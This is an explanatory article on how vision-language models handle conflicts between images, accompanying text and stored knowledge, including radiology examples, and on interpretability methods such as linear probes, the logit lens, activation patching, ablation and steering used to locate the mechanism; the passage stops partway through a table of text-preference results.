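# How vision-language models detect and resolve conflicts between image and text, and how the mechanism is located

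## Image and text conflicts, and how a vision-language model reads both

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about documents and charts, and, increasingly, help interpret medical scans. Sometimes the image conflicts with the text in the request. A caption may belong to another picture, or a question may assume an object that the picture lacks. The image can also conflict with what the model learned in training. The model still produces an answer, and researchers want to know whether the network represents both pieces of evidence, whether any part of it detects the conflict, and which parts determine the answer.

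The simplest case is a picture of a blue circle with the caption "an image of a red circle", followed by a question about the circle's colour. Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, built 5,600 such pairs from five shapes and eight colours. They kept the design simple to avoid other causes of wrong answers. With a street photograph, a model might answer wrongly because the object is hard to make out, the question is hard, or the model has learned what colour such objects usually have. A circle has no usual colour, and few people or models would mistake blue for red.

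### From the picture to the answer

Most current VLMs consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model, which *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes as the prevalent arrangement. The image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of equal squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that is not yet a word. Patches inside the blue circle, on its edge and outside it each get their own vector.

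The language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. The connector converts the patch vectors into image tokens, which are vectors of the same length and kind, so the language model can process them alongside the words. A connector can be a single matrix, a small network, or a Q-Former, which compresses the whole picture into a fixed number of vectors. InstructBLIP, one of the models tested in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), uses a Q-Former with 32. Developers typically start from an encoder that is already trained and train a new connector for each language model, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026). All the image evidence passes through the connector, so if the blue is lost there, nothing later in the network can recover it.

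In the common design, which *LatentLens* (2026) describes, the image tokens and text tokens then form one sequence. In the example, the sequence holds the patches of the picture, then the words of the caption, then those of the question. From here on, a single network processes the whole sequence.

That network is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, and 40 in the 13-billion one. At every token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update for position i at layer ℓ in this form:

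h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention sublayer, and f is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer. Because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, the same vector can hold evidence for both blue and red.

Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. Each attention sublayer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the position it is updating and compares it with a key vector at every position it may draw on. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. At the word "colour" in the question, one head might put most of its weight on the patches inside the circle while another puts most on the word "red" in the caption.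 The MLP sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the vector.

In this design, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. When the image comes first, the caption and question can therefore use information from the patches, but the patches cannot use information from the text. The vectors at the patch positions are the same whether the caption contains "red" or "blue", so any comparison between the image and the caption has to happen at a text position.

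The model's answer comes from the last token position of the prompt. After the top layer, the model multiplies the residual stream there by an output matrix, which gives each word in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. If the logit for "blue" is 2 higher than the logit for "red", "blue" is about 7.4 (e²) times as probable. When the picture supports one word and the caption supports the other, this gap shows which one the model favors and by how much. Each layer can widen, narrow or reverse it.

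Zhang, Yadav and colleagues traced how image information reaches the last position. They cut the attention links between groups of positions, over a window of nine layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. In LLaVA-1.5-13b, cutting the links from the image to the question in roughly the first five layers lowered the probability by about 60% on average across six kinds of question. Cutting them around layer 10 caused a smaller drop, and the patches showing the object in question mattered most there. Cutting the direct links from the image to the last position had little effect, but cutting those from the question words to the last position in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30% in one of the tasks. Image evidence therefore seems to reach the answer mainly through the question words. The experiment used ordinary questions that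 the model answered correctly, with no contradicting caption, so the route could be different under conflict.

An older design keeps the image out of the token sequence. BLIP (Salesforce, 2022) gives its text model separate cross-attention layers, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image encoder. Image evidence enters the text model only through these layers, so the entry point is easy to find. In the shared-sequence design, any attention head in any layer may carry image evidence, text evidence or a mixture. Despite their names, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use the shared-sequence design, passing the output of a Q-Former to a language model as tokens.

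### What can contradict what

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources a model can base an answer on: the image, the text in the prompt, and the knowledge stored in the model's parameters during training. Two sources conflict when they support facts that cannot both be true. Conflicts between the prompt text and stored knowledge also occur in text-only models, while the other two kinds require an image. It helps to divide conflicts between image and text further, according to what the text does.

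Nguyen and colleagues call the blue circle case a task-relevant direct modality conflict, because the caption gives explicit information that would answer the question and contradicts the picture. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the text less explicit by pairing a picture of a red square with a sentence stating that the square has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. This is the same kind of conflict, but the model can detect it only if it can work out that those wings are blue. The researchers also made the target harder to identify by shrinking it, covering part of it or surrounding it with other shapes.

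A question can also carry a false premise. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog surfing, with the question "What color is the ball?" The text offers no rival colour to choose, and the response they want is that the image contains no ball. Their dataset of 20,000 image-question-answer triples covers three types of mismatch. In an object conflict, the text mentions an object that is not in the image. In an attribute conflict, the objects match but a property differs, such as a red apple in the text and a green one in the image. In a relationship conflict, the objects match but their arrangement differs, such as a cat that is on the table in the text and on the floor in the image. The last two are similar to the caption case, except that the false claim is in the question. A model that simply picks a source cannot do well here, because the right response is to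 reject the question.

In an image-knowledge conflict, the image contradicts a regularity that the model absorbed in training, and the prompt may contain no false statement. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photographs of everyday objects, for example to make a strawberry blue, and resized objects so that a fly appears larger than a strawberry. Earlier research on text-only models, which they review, found that MLP sublayers often store the kind of knowledge these images contradict. Researchers can show that a model holds such knowledge by removing the picture. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) uses the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the". With text alone, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% and Gemma3 gave it 100%. With a picture that suggested the sun, those probabilities fell to 17% and 0.02%.

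These kinds of conflict can overlap. If a picture of a blue strawberry has the caption "a red strawberry", both the caption and the model's stored knowledge contradict the picture, and an answer of "red" would not show which of the two the model followed. To avoid this sort of problem, Tang and colleagues built their test set so that each example contains exactly one conflict.

### Which answer counts as correct

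When an image and its caption conflict, the correct answer depends on which of the two the question asks about. If a blue circle is captioned "red", the answer is blue when the question is what colour the picture shows, and red when it is what colour the caption names. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired, for example, a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked sometimes about the image and sometimes about the caption, so that the right answer to one question was the typical error on the other.

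Asking about both the caption and the image helps avoid overestimating a model's skill. On conflicting pairs made from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small object photographs, Qwen2.5-VL reported the caption correctly 98.3% of the time and the image 34.5% of the time. An experiment that asked only about the caption would have made the model look nearly perfect at keeping the two sources apart.

When an image conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, a small change in the question's wording can also change which source gives the right answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues show a model a blue strawberry and ask either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" The model should answer the first question from the image (blue) and the second from stored knowledge (red).

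Other studies define no correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues score whether the output matches the image or the caption. Zhang, Wang and colleagues go further and define the conflict itself by the model's behaviour. They give the model the question with the image alone, then with the text alone, and count the case as a conflict if the two answers differ. They then give the model both sources and classify its answer as vision-following, text-following or neither. The text-following ratio is the number of text-following answers divided by the number that follow either source.

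This has an advantage, since a caption may be more trustworthy than a small or half-hidden shape, and following it is then not a mistake. But the ratio leaves out every answer that follows neither source. With 45 text-following answers, 15 vision-following answers and 40 others, the text-following ratio is 75%, although the model followed the text in fewer than half the cases. The ratio also depends on the model, because the same picture and sentence can conflict for one model and agree for another that misreads the picture. For their main comparison between models, the researchers therefore kept only the cases that a model answered correctly from each source alone. A text-following ratio of 75% in one study and an accuracy of 25% in another may describe the same behaviour or very different behaviour.

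### Encoding, detection and resolution

If a question asks what colour the circle in the picture is and the model wrongly answers "red", several different failures could explain the error.

The encoder or the connector may have lost the color blue, or the later layers may hold no usable trace of it. These possibilities concern encoding, that is, whether a piece of evidence is present in the model's internal activations, regardless of whether it affects the answer.

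Alternatively, the network may encode both colours without marking that they disagree. Conflict detection means an internal signal that distinguishes inputs whose image and text disagree from those whose image and text agree. It requires the network to encode the relevant information from both, since a mismatch can't be detected if one side is missing.

The network may also encode both colours and a signal that they differ, yet still answer with the caption's colour. Conflict resolution is the process that determines whether the answer follows the image or the text. It can happen without detection. If one attention head adds evidence for red to the residual stream and another adds evidence for blue, the larger contribution can determine the output without any component having compared the two.

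A correct answer is no more informative, because a model can answer "blue" either after evaluating the caption and rejecting it or without using the caption at all.

Hua and colleagues treat three possible failures as separate hypotheses: VLMs may fail to encode the two sources, fail to detect the inconsistency, or fail to organise their activations around the source that the prompt requests. Nguyen and colleagues explain why the output alone cannot distinguish detection from resolution. An intervention that changes the answer from "red" to "blue" might have strengthened an internal signal of disagreement, or it might only have changed how much weight the model gives each source. Researchers therefore study the activations themselves, using linear probes, which predict a property from the activations, and activation patching, which swaps activations between runs.

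Tang and colleagues make a related distinction between objective conflict, which exists in the input, and effective conflict, which occurs when a step in the model's written reasoning relies on incompatible facts. In three reasoning models, between 78% and 90% of the samples with an objective conflict also showed an effective one. An automated annotator inferred these labels from the models' generated text. Effective conflict is not quite the same as detection, because a step could rely on incompatible facts without any internal signal that flags the incompatibility.

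### A report that contradicts the scan

The distinction has a practical use in radiology, where a chest X-ray usually comes with text such as the reason for the examination, an earlier report or a preliminary note. Any of these can be out of date or belong to another patient. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) argue in *MC-CXR* that handling such material takes four abilities that accuracy on the image alone cannot separate. The model has to recognise what the X-ray shows, parse the accompanying text, identify whether they agree, and decide which should determine the answer.

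For each of 240 cases, a radiologist confirmed the finding on the X-ray and chose a plausible false one. The team then rewrote the accompanying text to imply the false finding, and ten models picked a diagnosis from 12 labels. When a model had answered correctly from the X-ray alone, a misleading preliminary note changed its answer 78.1% of the time on average, and 85.3% of the changed answers matched the false finding. Some of the initially correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since image-only accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 35.8% and blind guessing among 12 labels gives 8.3%. In those cases, there was little image evidence for the text to overrule. The exact rates are also not very reliable, because a single radiologist curated the cases and, in a pilot, a prompt that warned GPT-5.5 about conflicts reduced the switching.

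Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, come closer to separating the explanations because they also tested each source alone. The models had to label a chest X-ray as normal or abnormal. When the researchers attached text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18 and Qwen-2 VL's from 0.81 to 0.20. From the X-ray alone, GPT-5 scored 0.67 and Qwen-2 VL scored 0.50, which is chance level. GPT-5 therefore had some usable image evidence, but its answers still followed the conflicting text. Qwen-2 VL's answers show no sign that it had usable image evidence, though such evidence might still be present in its activations without reaching the output.

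Normal benchmark scores would not have exposed either problem. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports results on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. Four of the systems tested did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite label. A developer who wants to repair such a system needs to know whether it fails to extract the finding from the image or extracts it and then follows the note. A better image encoder may help with the first failure but will do little for the second.

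## Methods for locating a mechanism inside the model

Researchers use six main methods to find out whether a model lost a piece of evidence or encoded it but gave an answer that contradicts it. Linear probes, the logit lens and comparisons of attention weights only read the activations of an ordinary run. Activation patching, ablation and steering change the model's computation during a run and measure the effect on the answer. The first three methods can show that the activations contain information about the colour blue, for example, but only an intervention can show that the answer depends on it, and interventions can mislead in different ways.

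### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. To test whether a model encodes the colour of a circle, a researcher runs it on many pictures, saves the residual stream at one layer and position, and labels each saved vector with the colour in the picture. For a yes-or-no property such as "the picture shows blue", the probe computes

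p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the saved activation, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model. The researcher then tests the probe on examples it has not seen. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) trained such probes at ten evenly spaced layers of each model to see how early the colour becomes readable.

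A high score shows that the information is present in a form a linear classifier can read, but not that the model uses it, since the later layers may not depend on the direction w at all. A low score is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the colour could be at another position or in a form a linear classifier can't read.

A probe can also score well by using the wrong information. If every conflicting caption in the training set contained "red" and every agreeing one contained "blue", a probe could detect conflict from the caption alone. Researchers can prevent this by using each colour equally often in both groups, in the pictures and in the captions, and by testing the probe on colour pairs that were not in the training set. Another control gives each colour pair an arbitrary label. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones, its score mostly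 reflects its capacity to memorise. Even with these controls, the probe may be detecting features correlated with colour rather than colour itself. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better separate the two.

With balanced data, a successful linear probe for conflict shows more than a successful probe for colour, because it shows that the network has already combined the image and caption colours somewhere. If the activation held the two colours as separate signals, the probe's score would be the sum of one number for the image (a for blue, a′ for red) and one for the caption (b for blue, b′ for red), with the constant absorbed into them. Scoring both agreeing inputs below zero would require a + b < 0 and a′ + b′ < 0, so the sum of all four numbers would have to be negative. Scoring both conflicting inputs above zero would require a + b′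 > 0 and a′ + b > 0, so the same sum would have to be positive. No linear probe could meet both requirements. Even when a probe succeeds, the combination it detects could be a by-product that the model never uses.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation. For a word t at layer ℓ, it computes

logit(t, ℓ) = LN(h(ℓ)) · W[t]

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream at the last token position, LN is the normalisation that the model applies before its output layer, and W[t] is the part of the output matrix that belongs to t. The result shows which word would be ahead if the model stopped at that layer. For a picture of a blue banana, a researcher can follow the logits of "blue" and "yellow" upwards through the network and note the layer at which one overtakes the other.

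A model's vocabulary has several tokens for the same word, for example with a capital letter or a space in front. Neither answer may seem to have a clear lead when the model gives a higher logit to a form that the researcher isn't tracking. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore take the highest logit among six written forms of each answer.

A high logit for "blue" under the logit lens shows that the activation already points towards that word. A low logit is hard to interpret, because the output matrix only has to decode the final layer, and earlier layers may encode the colour differently. A probe trained on the same layer may still find it. The lens is also usually applied at the last position, while the colour may still be at the image tokens. The preference for "blue" becomes visible at the layer where its logit overtakes that of "yellow", but the components that caused it may be several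 layers earlier.

Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can also apply the lens to a single attention head. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) run the model on the same picture with two different prompts, subtract the head's output under one prompt from its output under the other, and project the difference into the vocabulary. If one of the competing colour words is among the 20 highest or 20 lowest scores, the head writes evidence about the answer directly. This test misses heads that influence the answer by changing what later components read. Most of the heads that mattered in their interventions almost never passed it.

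### Comparing attention weights

Adding up an attention head's weights on the image tokens gives the fraction of its attention that goes to the image. A researcher averages this fraction over each of two groups of inputs, such as those with conflicting captions and those with agreeing captions, and subtracts the second average from the first. If a head averages 0.55 in the first group and 0.33 in the second, the difference is 0.22.

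A difference in attention weights shows that the head treats the two groups differently, but not that it affects the answer, because the weights don't measure the value vectors they multiply. A head can put 90% of its attention on one patch and still add almost nothing to the residual stream if the patch's value vector is close to zero. Comparing weights can also miss heads that do affect the answer. In PaliGemma, Lietzow and colleagues found heads that clearly influenced the answer but attended to the image about equally under both prompts, because their outputs changed while their attention did not. Tang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the heads' outputs, rather than their weights, at positions with and without an effective conflict.

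Attention can differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to conflict. For example, a longer caption adds positions that compete for attention, so the image's share may fall. Testing many heads also produces false positives. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 51 of the 1,024 heads even if none responded to conflict. Comparing attention takes little compute and is useful for finding candidate heads, which then need to be tested by intervention.

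### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run, to see whether the answer changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. In the source run, the model processes one input and the researcher saves its activations. In the target run, the model processes a second input that leads to a different answer. In the patched run, the model processes the second input again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved one before the remaining layers run. If the answer moves towards that of the source run, the saved activation carries information about the difference between the two inputs that affects the answer.

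Researchers usually repeat activation patching for many components. They can replace the residual stream at a given layer and position, the output of an MLP sublayer, or the output of a single attention head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller components later. A patch normally affects everything downstream of it. Path patching is a more precise variant in which the replaced activation reaches only one chosen later component, which shows whether the two components are directly connected.

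To measure the effect, most researchers use the gap between the logits of the two competing answers. Take a picture of a blue strawberry. In the source run, the prompt asks what colour strawberries usually are, and the model answers "red". In the target run, the prompt asks what colour this strawberry is, and the model answers "blue". Let Δ be the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". The restoration score of a patch is

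R = (Δ patched − Δ target) / (Δ source − Δ target)

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it reproduced the source run's gap in full. Suppose Δ is +4 in the source run and −6 in the target run, and patching one head raises it to −1. Then

R = (−1 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6)) = 5 / 10 = 0.5

The patch closes half the distance, but "blue" is still ahead by 1, so the model gives the same answer. In this example, the answer flips only when the score passes 0.6. With a source gap of +8 and a target gap of −1, a patch that raises the gap to +1 flips the answer even though it scores only 2/9, or about 0.22.

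Lietzow and colleagues therefore also report the flip rate, the share of examples in which the patch changes the model's top answer. It shows whether an effect is large enough to matter for behaviour, but it misses partial effects, and researchers have to specify what counts as a flip. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched LLaVA-NeXT, 96% of the outputs changed in some way, but only 60% changed from the colour in the image to the object's usual colour.

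Unlike the probability of the right answer, the gap between logits is unaffected by components that raise every colour word equally. It also behaves more evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Probability can also hide components that work against an answer. If the answer has a probability of only 3% in the target run, no patch can lower it by more than 3 points. Zhang and Nanda looked for two heads in the language model GPT-2 small that earlier research had shown to hurt performance on a task. They found both by measuring logit differences, but only one by measuring probability.

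But a logit difference can rise just because a patch has damaged the model. In the strawberry example, a patch that scrambled the later layers until "red" and "blue" were equally likely would bring Δ from −6 to 0. Its restoration score would be 0.6 even though it restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately helps catch this. The score also becomes unstable when the source and target gaps are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

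### What differs between the two runs

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the source and target inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark.

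To study a conflict, a researcher can change the image and keep the prompt the same. The source run might show a yellow banana and the target run a blue one, both with the question "What color is this banana?" This contrast finds components that carry the colour in the picture. It is less informative about how the model handles disagreement, because replacing the blue banana with a yellow one changes the colour and removes the conflict at the same time.

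Alternatively, the researcher can keep the blue banana and change the prompt, asking once about this banana and once about bananas in general. Components that read the colour from the image may behave identically in both runs, in which case patching them has no effect even if the model relies on them. This comparison identifies components that respond to the question. Some of these may have no special role in conflicts and might behave the same way for a yellow banana.

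Lietzow and colleagues mainly vary the prompt, repeat the analysis with varied images as a check, and suggest combining the two in a design with four conditions. The researcher would measure a head's effect when the prompt changes but the image still shows the blue banana, repeat the measurement with the yellow banana, and subtract the second effect from the first. If the head only follows the instruction, the two effects should be about equal. A larger effect with the blue banana would suggest that the head plays a role in the conflict itself.

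A third option, for a picture with a false caption, is to keep the image and question the same and change the caption from "red" to "blue". This locates components that carry the caption's claim. Studies that use different contrasts may report different heads without contradicting each other.

### Which positions to patch

The position of the patch matters as much as the contrast. The simplest choice is the last token position, because the model's answer is computed from it. If the prompts end in the same token, patching that position before the first layer changes nothing, so the restoration score is 0. Patching the residual stream there after the top layer must give a score of 1, because the output depends on nothing else. Every model's curve therefore rises from 0 to 1, but the depth at which it rises shows when the information that decides the answer has reached the last position.

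A patch at the last position in an early or middle layer can fail even if the model relies heavily on the image, because the evidence may still be at the image tokens, where later layers of the target run will read the old colour. Lietzow and colleagues patch only the last position and note that their method may therefore underestimate components that act earlier in the sequence.

Patching the image tokens tests whether the evidence is still at those positions. When the image comes before the text, this works only if the image differs between the runs, because changing the prompt doesn't affect the activations at the image tokens. The patch would replace each vector with an identical copy and have no effect. Even when the image differs, the effect must disappear near the top of the network, because no information can move from the image tokens to the answer position after the last attention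 sublayer.

A researcher can also replace the residual stream at all positions of one layer, which sounds like the most thorough test of that layer. Let H(ℓ) be the complete set of vectors after layer ℓ. In the shared-sequence design, the image and the words enter at the bottom of the network, so the next layer computes its output from H(ℓ) and nothing else:

H(ℓ+1) = F(H(ℓ))

where F stands for everything that layer ℓ+1 does. The layer after that depends only on H(ℓ+1), and so on up to the logits. Once H(ℓ) holds the source run's values at every position, all later activations are the source run's as well, and so is the first word of the answer. The restoration score is 1 whether the researcher chose layer 3 or layer 30.

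Such a patch therefore can't single out a layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied it at the layer where they saw the two answers competing in their logit-lens analysis, and took the many changed answers as evidence that this layer drives the decision. If the replacement was complete, the same patch at any other layer should have produced the same first words. Their comparison with partial patches is more informative because, when they replaced only the image tokens or only the text tokens, the other positions kept their values from the target run. The result therefore shows which positions still held the relevant information at that layer.

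The argument is limited to the residual stream. Replacing only the attention outputs of one layer leaves the contributions of all the lower layers in place. It also applies strictly to the first word of the answer, because when the model generates a second word, its lower layers attend to activations from below the patch, which still come from the target run. The argument fails for models in which the image enters at several layers.

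Patching several neighbouring layers at once causes a milder version of the same difficulty. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 or 10 MLP sublayers and compared the results with the summed effects of patching each sublayer alone. The joint patches produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sums. Such a peak reflects the combined effect of the window and may not be due to any one layer in it.

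### From noisy images to matched pairs

Patching became common in research on text-only models, where replacing one word is enough to create a second input. Applying it to images required a way to change the picture. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, used random noise. They asked BLIP questions about photographs, such as "What is the color of the animal?", and saved its activations. They then multiplied all 577 vectors from the image encoder by random noise, which made the model answer wrongly, and restored the saved activations one layer and one token at a time. This method is called causal tracing. Their score has the same form as the restoration score but uses the probability of the correct answer instead of the logit gap.

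Averaged over 200 examples, restoring an activation helped mainly in the last of the 12 layers of BLIP's question encoder and in the last three layers of its answer decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP may process the image and the question separately until the end, or that the last layers may override the contributions of earlier ones. BLIP's design suggests a third explanation. Its cross-attention layers repeatedly read from the image encoder, so an activation restored in an early layer mixes with noisy image evidence in every layer above it. This could make early layers look unimportant regardless of their normal role.

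The noise was also a problem. Palit and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5, so that restoring the answer would be neither trivial nor impossible. They could not explain why more noise did not always reduce performance further. Working with text-only models, Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason to distrust noise. In one of their tasks, certain attention heads in GPT-2 small normally placed 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise added to the input, the heads split their attention between the correct name (26%) and the wrong one (21%). The noise had disrupted how the heads worked as well as removing information. Swapping one name for another kept the heads' normal pattern and only exchanged the names' roles. In a separate task with GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapped words did.

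*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) extends swapping to images. Its method, NOTICE, replaces noise with pairs of real images that differ in one aspect of meaning, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model has to choose between two options, such as "happy" or "angry" for a photograph of a face. To corrupt the text instead, the researchers replace both options with wrong ones from another example. They applied the method to BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, using three sets of images covering objects and actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions.

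On BLIP, using noise revealed effects only in the last MLP layer, while using image pairs also revealed effects in the middle layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the image-pair result more plausible, partly because many studies of language models emphasise the middle layers. That agreement is not strong evidence that the method is right. They have stronger evidence from editing one element of a photograph with an image generator, which produced a similar pattern even though the edit keeps most of the background, unlike a switch to a separate photograph.

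The researchers then looked for heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations above the average in all three tasks. They found three such heads in BLIP and described what each does by examining where it attends:

- Head 0 in layer 3 performs object detection. It links a word to the patches that show the object, and it is the only one of the three that mattered under both image and text corruption.
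- Head 3 in layer 5 performs object suppression, attending away from the patches that match the word. With facial expressions, it behaves differently and suppresses outliers instead.
- Head 11 in layer 0 performs outlier suppression. Outliers here are uninformative patches that draw extremely high attention in most heads, and this head spreads its attention over the other patches.

In LLaVA, seven heads mattered under both kinds of corruption, and all seven suppressed outliers. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that BLIP's cross-attention heads connect words to image regions and that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

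Patching gives stronger evidence that these heads matter than the attention maps give for what the heads do, because the maps have the weaknesses of any reading of attention weights. The two models' maps are also not quite comparable. For BLIP, the researchers examined attention to the image from the answer word, and for LLaVA, from the marker at the end of the prompt that opens the model's reply. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found a route through the question words in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13b, so the LLaVA model examined here may well have heads at those positions that connect words to image regions, and these maps would not show them.

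### Ablation and scaling

Patching an activation from the source run into the target run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the source answer. Ablation removes a component's output to test whether the component is necessary for an answer the model already gives. A component can pass one test and fail the other, as a small circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose head C writes "red" only if heads A and B both send it a signal. Patching A or B alone has no effect because the other signal is still missing, so patching finds only C, while ablation finds all three heads. If C instead needs a signal from just one of them, patching either A or B restores the answer, but ablating A changes nothing because B still sends a signal.

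Evidence that a head is sufficient also doesn't establish that the head made the decision. When a researcher copies a head's output from the source run, that output depends on all the earlier layers of that run, so the head may only have passed on a decision made earlier.

Real models contain backups like the one in the second circuit, with some normally inactive heads starting to contribute when another head fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked less than a third as important as it was. Removing heads in groups as well as one at a time helps expose these backups.

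The most common form is zero ablation, which replaces the component's output with zeros. Scaling is a more general version:

z → αz

where z is the head's output and α is a number that the researcher chooses. A value of 1 leaves the head alone, 0 removes it, 2 doubles its contribution and −1 reverses it. If the share of image-based answers rises steadily with α, the head probably favours the image, at least under those conditions. Hua and colleagues, for example, found heads that they could manipulate to make a model better at reporting the source that the prompt asks about.

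Zero ablation and scaling can both push activations outside their normal range. For example, one component of a head's output might vary between 4 and 6, averaging 5, and later layers might have adapted to that range. Setting the component to 0 removes its constant part as well as its variation, and tripling it gives values between 12 and 18. The later layers have never received such values, so the answer may change because the model malfunctions. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper about an interpretability software library, states that zero ablation is out of distribution by construction. The LessWrong post *how to think about activation patching* observes that zeroing all the input tokens, the extreme case, would destroy the model's performance and teach us very little.

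Mean ablation is less disruptive because it replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which would be 5 in this example. Researchers can also patch in the output from a run with the competing answer, which tests necessity using values the model does produce. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that researchers have not agreed on a standard.

The best protection against a misleading result is to check what else changed. If ablating ten heads changes a model's answer from "red" to "blue", ablating ten random heads from the same layers should not do the same, and the model should still answer ordinary questions correctly. It also helps to test the opposite case, as Lietzow and colleagues do when they ablate the same heads under a prompt that asks about the image and one that asks about stored knowledge. General damage to the model should harm both kinds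 of answer.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run to push the model towards a behaviour. A common way to obtain the vector is to average the activations at one layer over two groups of inputs and subtract:

d = mean(h, group 1) − mean(h, group 2)

h → h + αd

To make a model rely more on images, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used pictures of objects in unusual colours as group 1 and normal pictures as group 2. They computed the vector from 200 examples, tested it on 293 others, and added it at every token position, because adding it only at the last token had no effect. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many separate features. This let them strengthen 50 features linked to the image and weaken 50 linked to stored knowledge, instead of shifting the activation along a single direction.

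A successful result shows that a change in that direction is enough to influence the answer, but not that the model itself uses the direction to settle conflicts. The vector contains every average difference between the two groups, including any difference in brightness or in the kinds of objects shown. A large α can also push activations outside their normal range, as scaling can. For comparison, adding a random vector of the same length shows how much any push of that size would change the answer.

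A net gain in accuracy can also hide new errors. In InternVL2, steering at layer 3 raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points by correcting 16 answers, but it also made 6 previously correct answers wrong.

The layer where steering works best does not reliably show where the model makes its decision. In the same model, steering at the layer where the image answer overtakes the stored one in the logit lens improved accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues think the vector has to be added before the model begins to settle on an answer. More layers can also act on a vector added early, so its effect can be large even if the early layers normally play no part in choosing between the two colours.

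## What decides whether the image or the text wins

Modality preference is how strongly a model favours the text's answer or the image's answer when the two differ. Published measurements seem to contradict each other. In some studies, VLMs accept false text that the image plainly contradicts, while in others most models follow the image. Hua and colleagues found different preferences even among models of the same size, with InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favouring the image. Any proposed mechanism has to explain all of these results, so it helps to know how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tests.

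### Trust in false text

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten VLMs 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of websites. They tested each question with text that supported the right answer, text that supported a wrong answer, and an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. For the websites, the text was the page's HTML, and the false version contained another brand's name. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

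Many models followed the false text anyway. LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 79% of the questions about photographs correctly without added text, but only 29% with a false passage. The researchers call this "blind faith in text". They measure it with a text preference ratio, which has the same definition as the text-following ratio described earlier. With false text, five of the ten models had these ratios:

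| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
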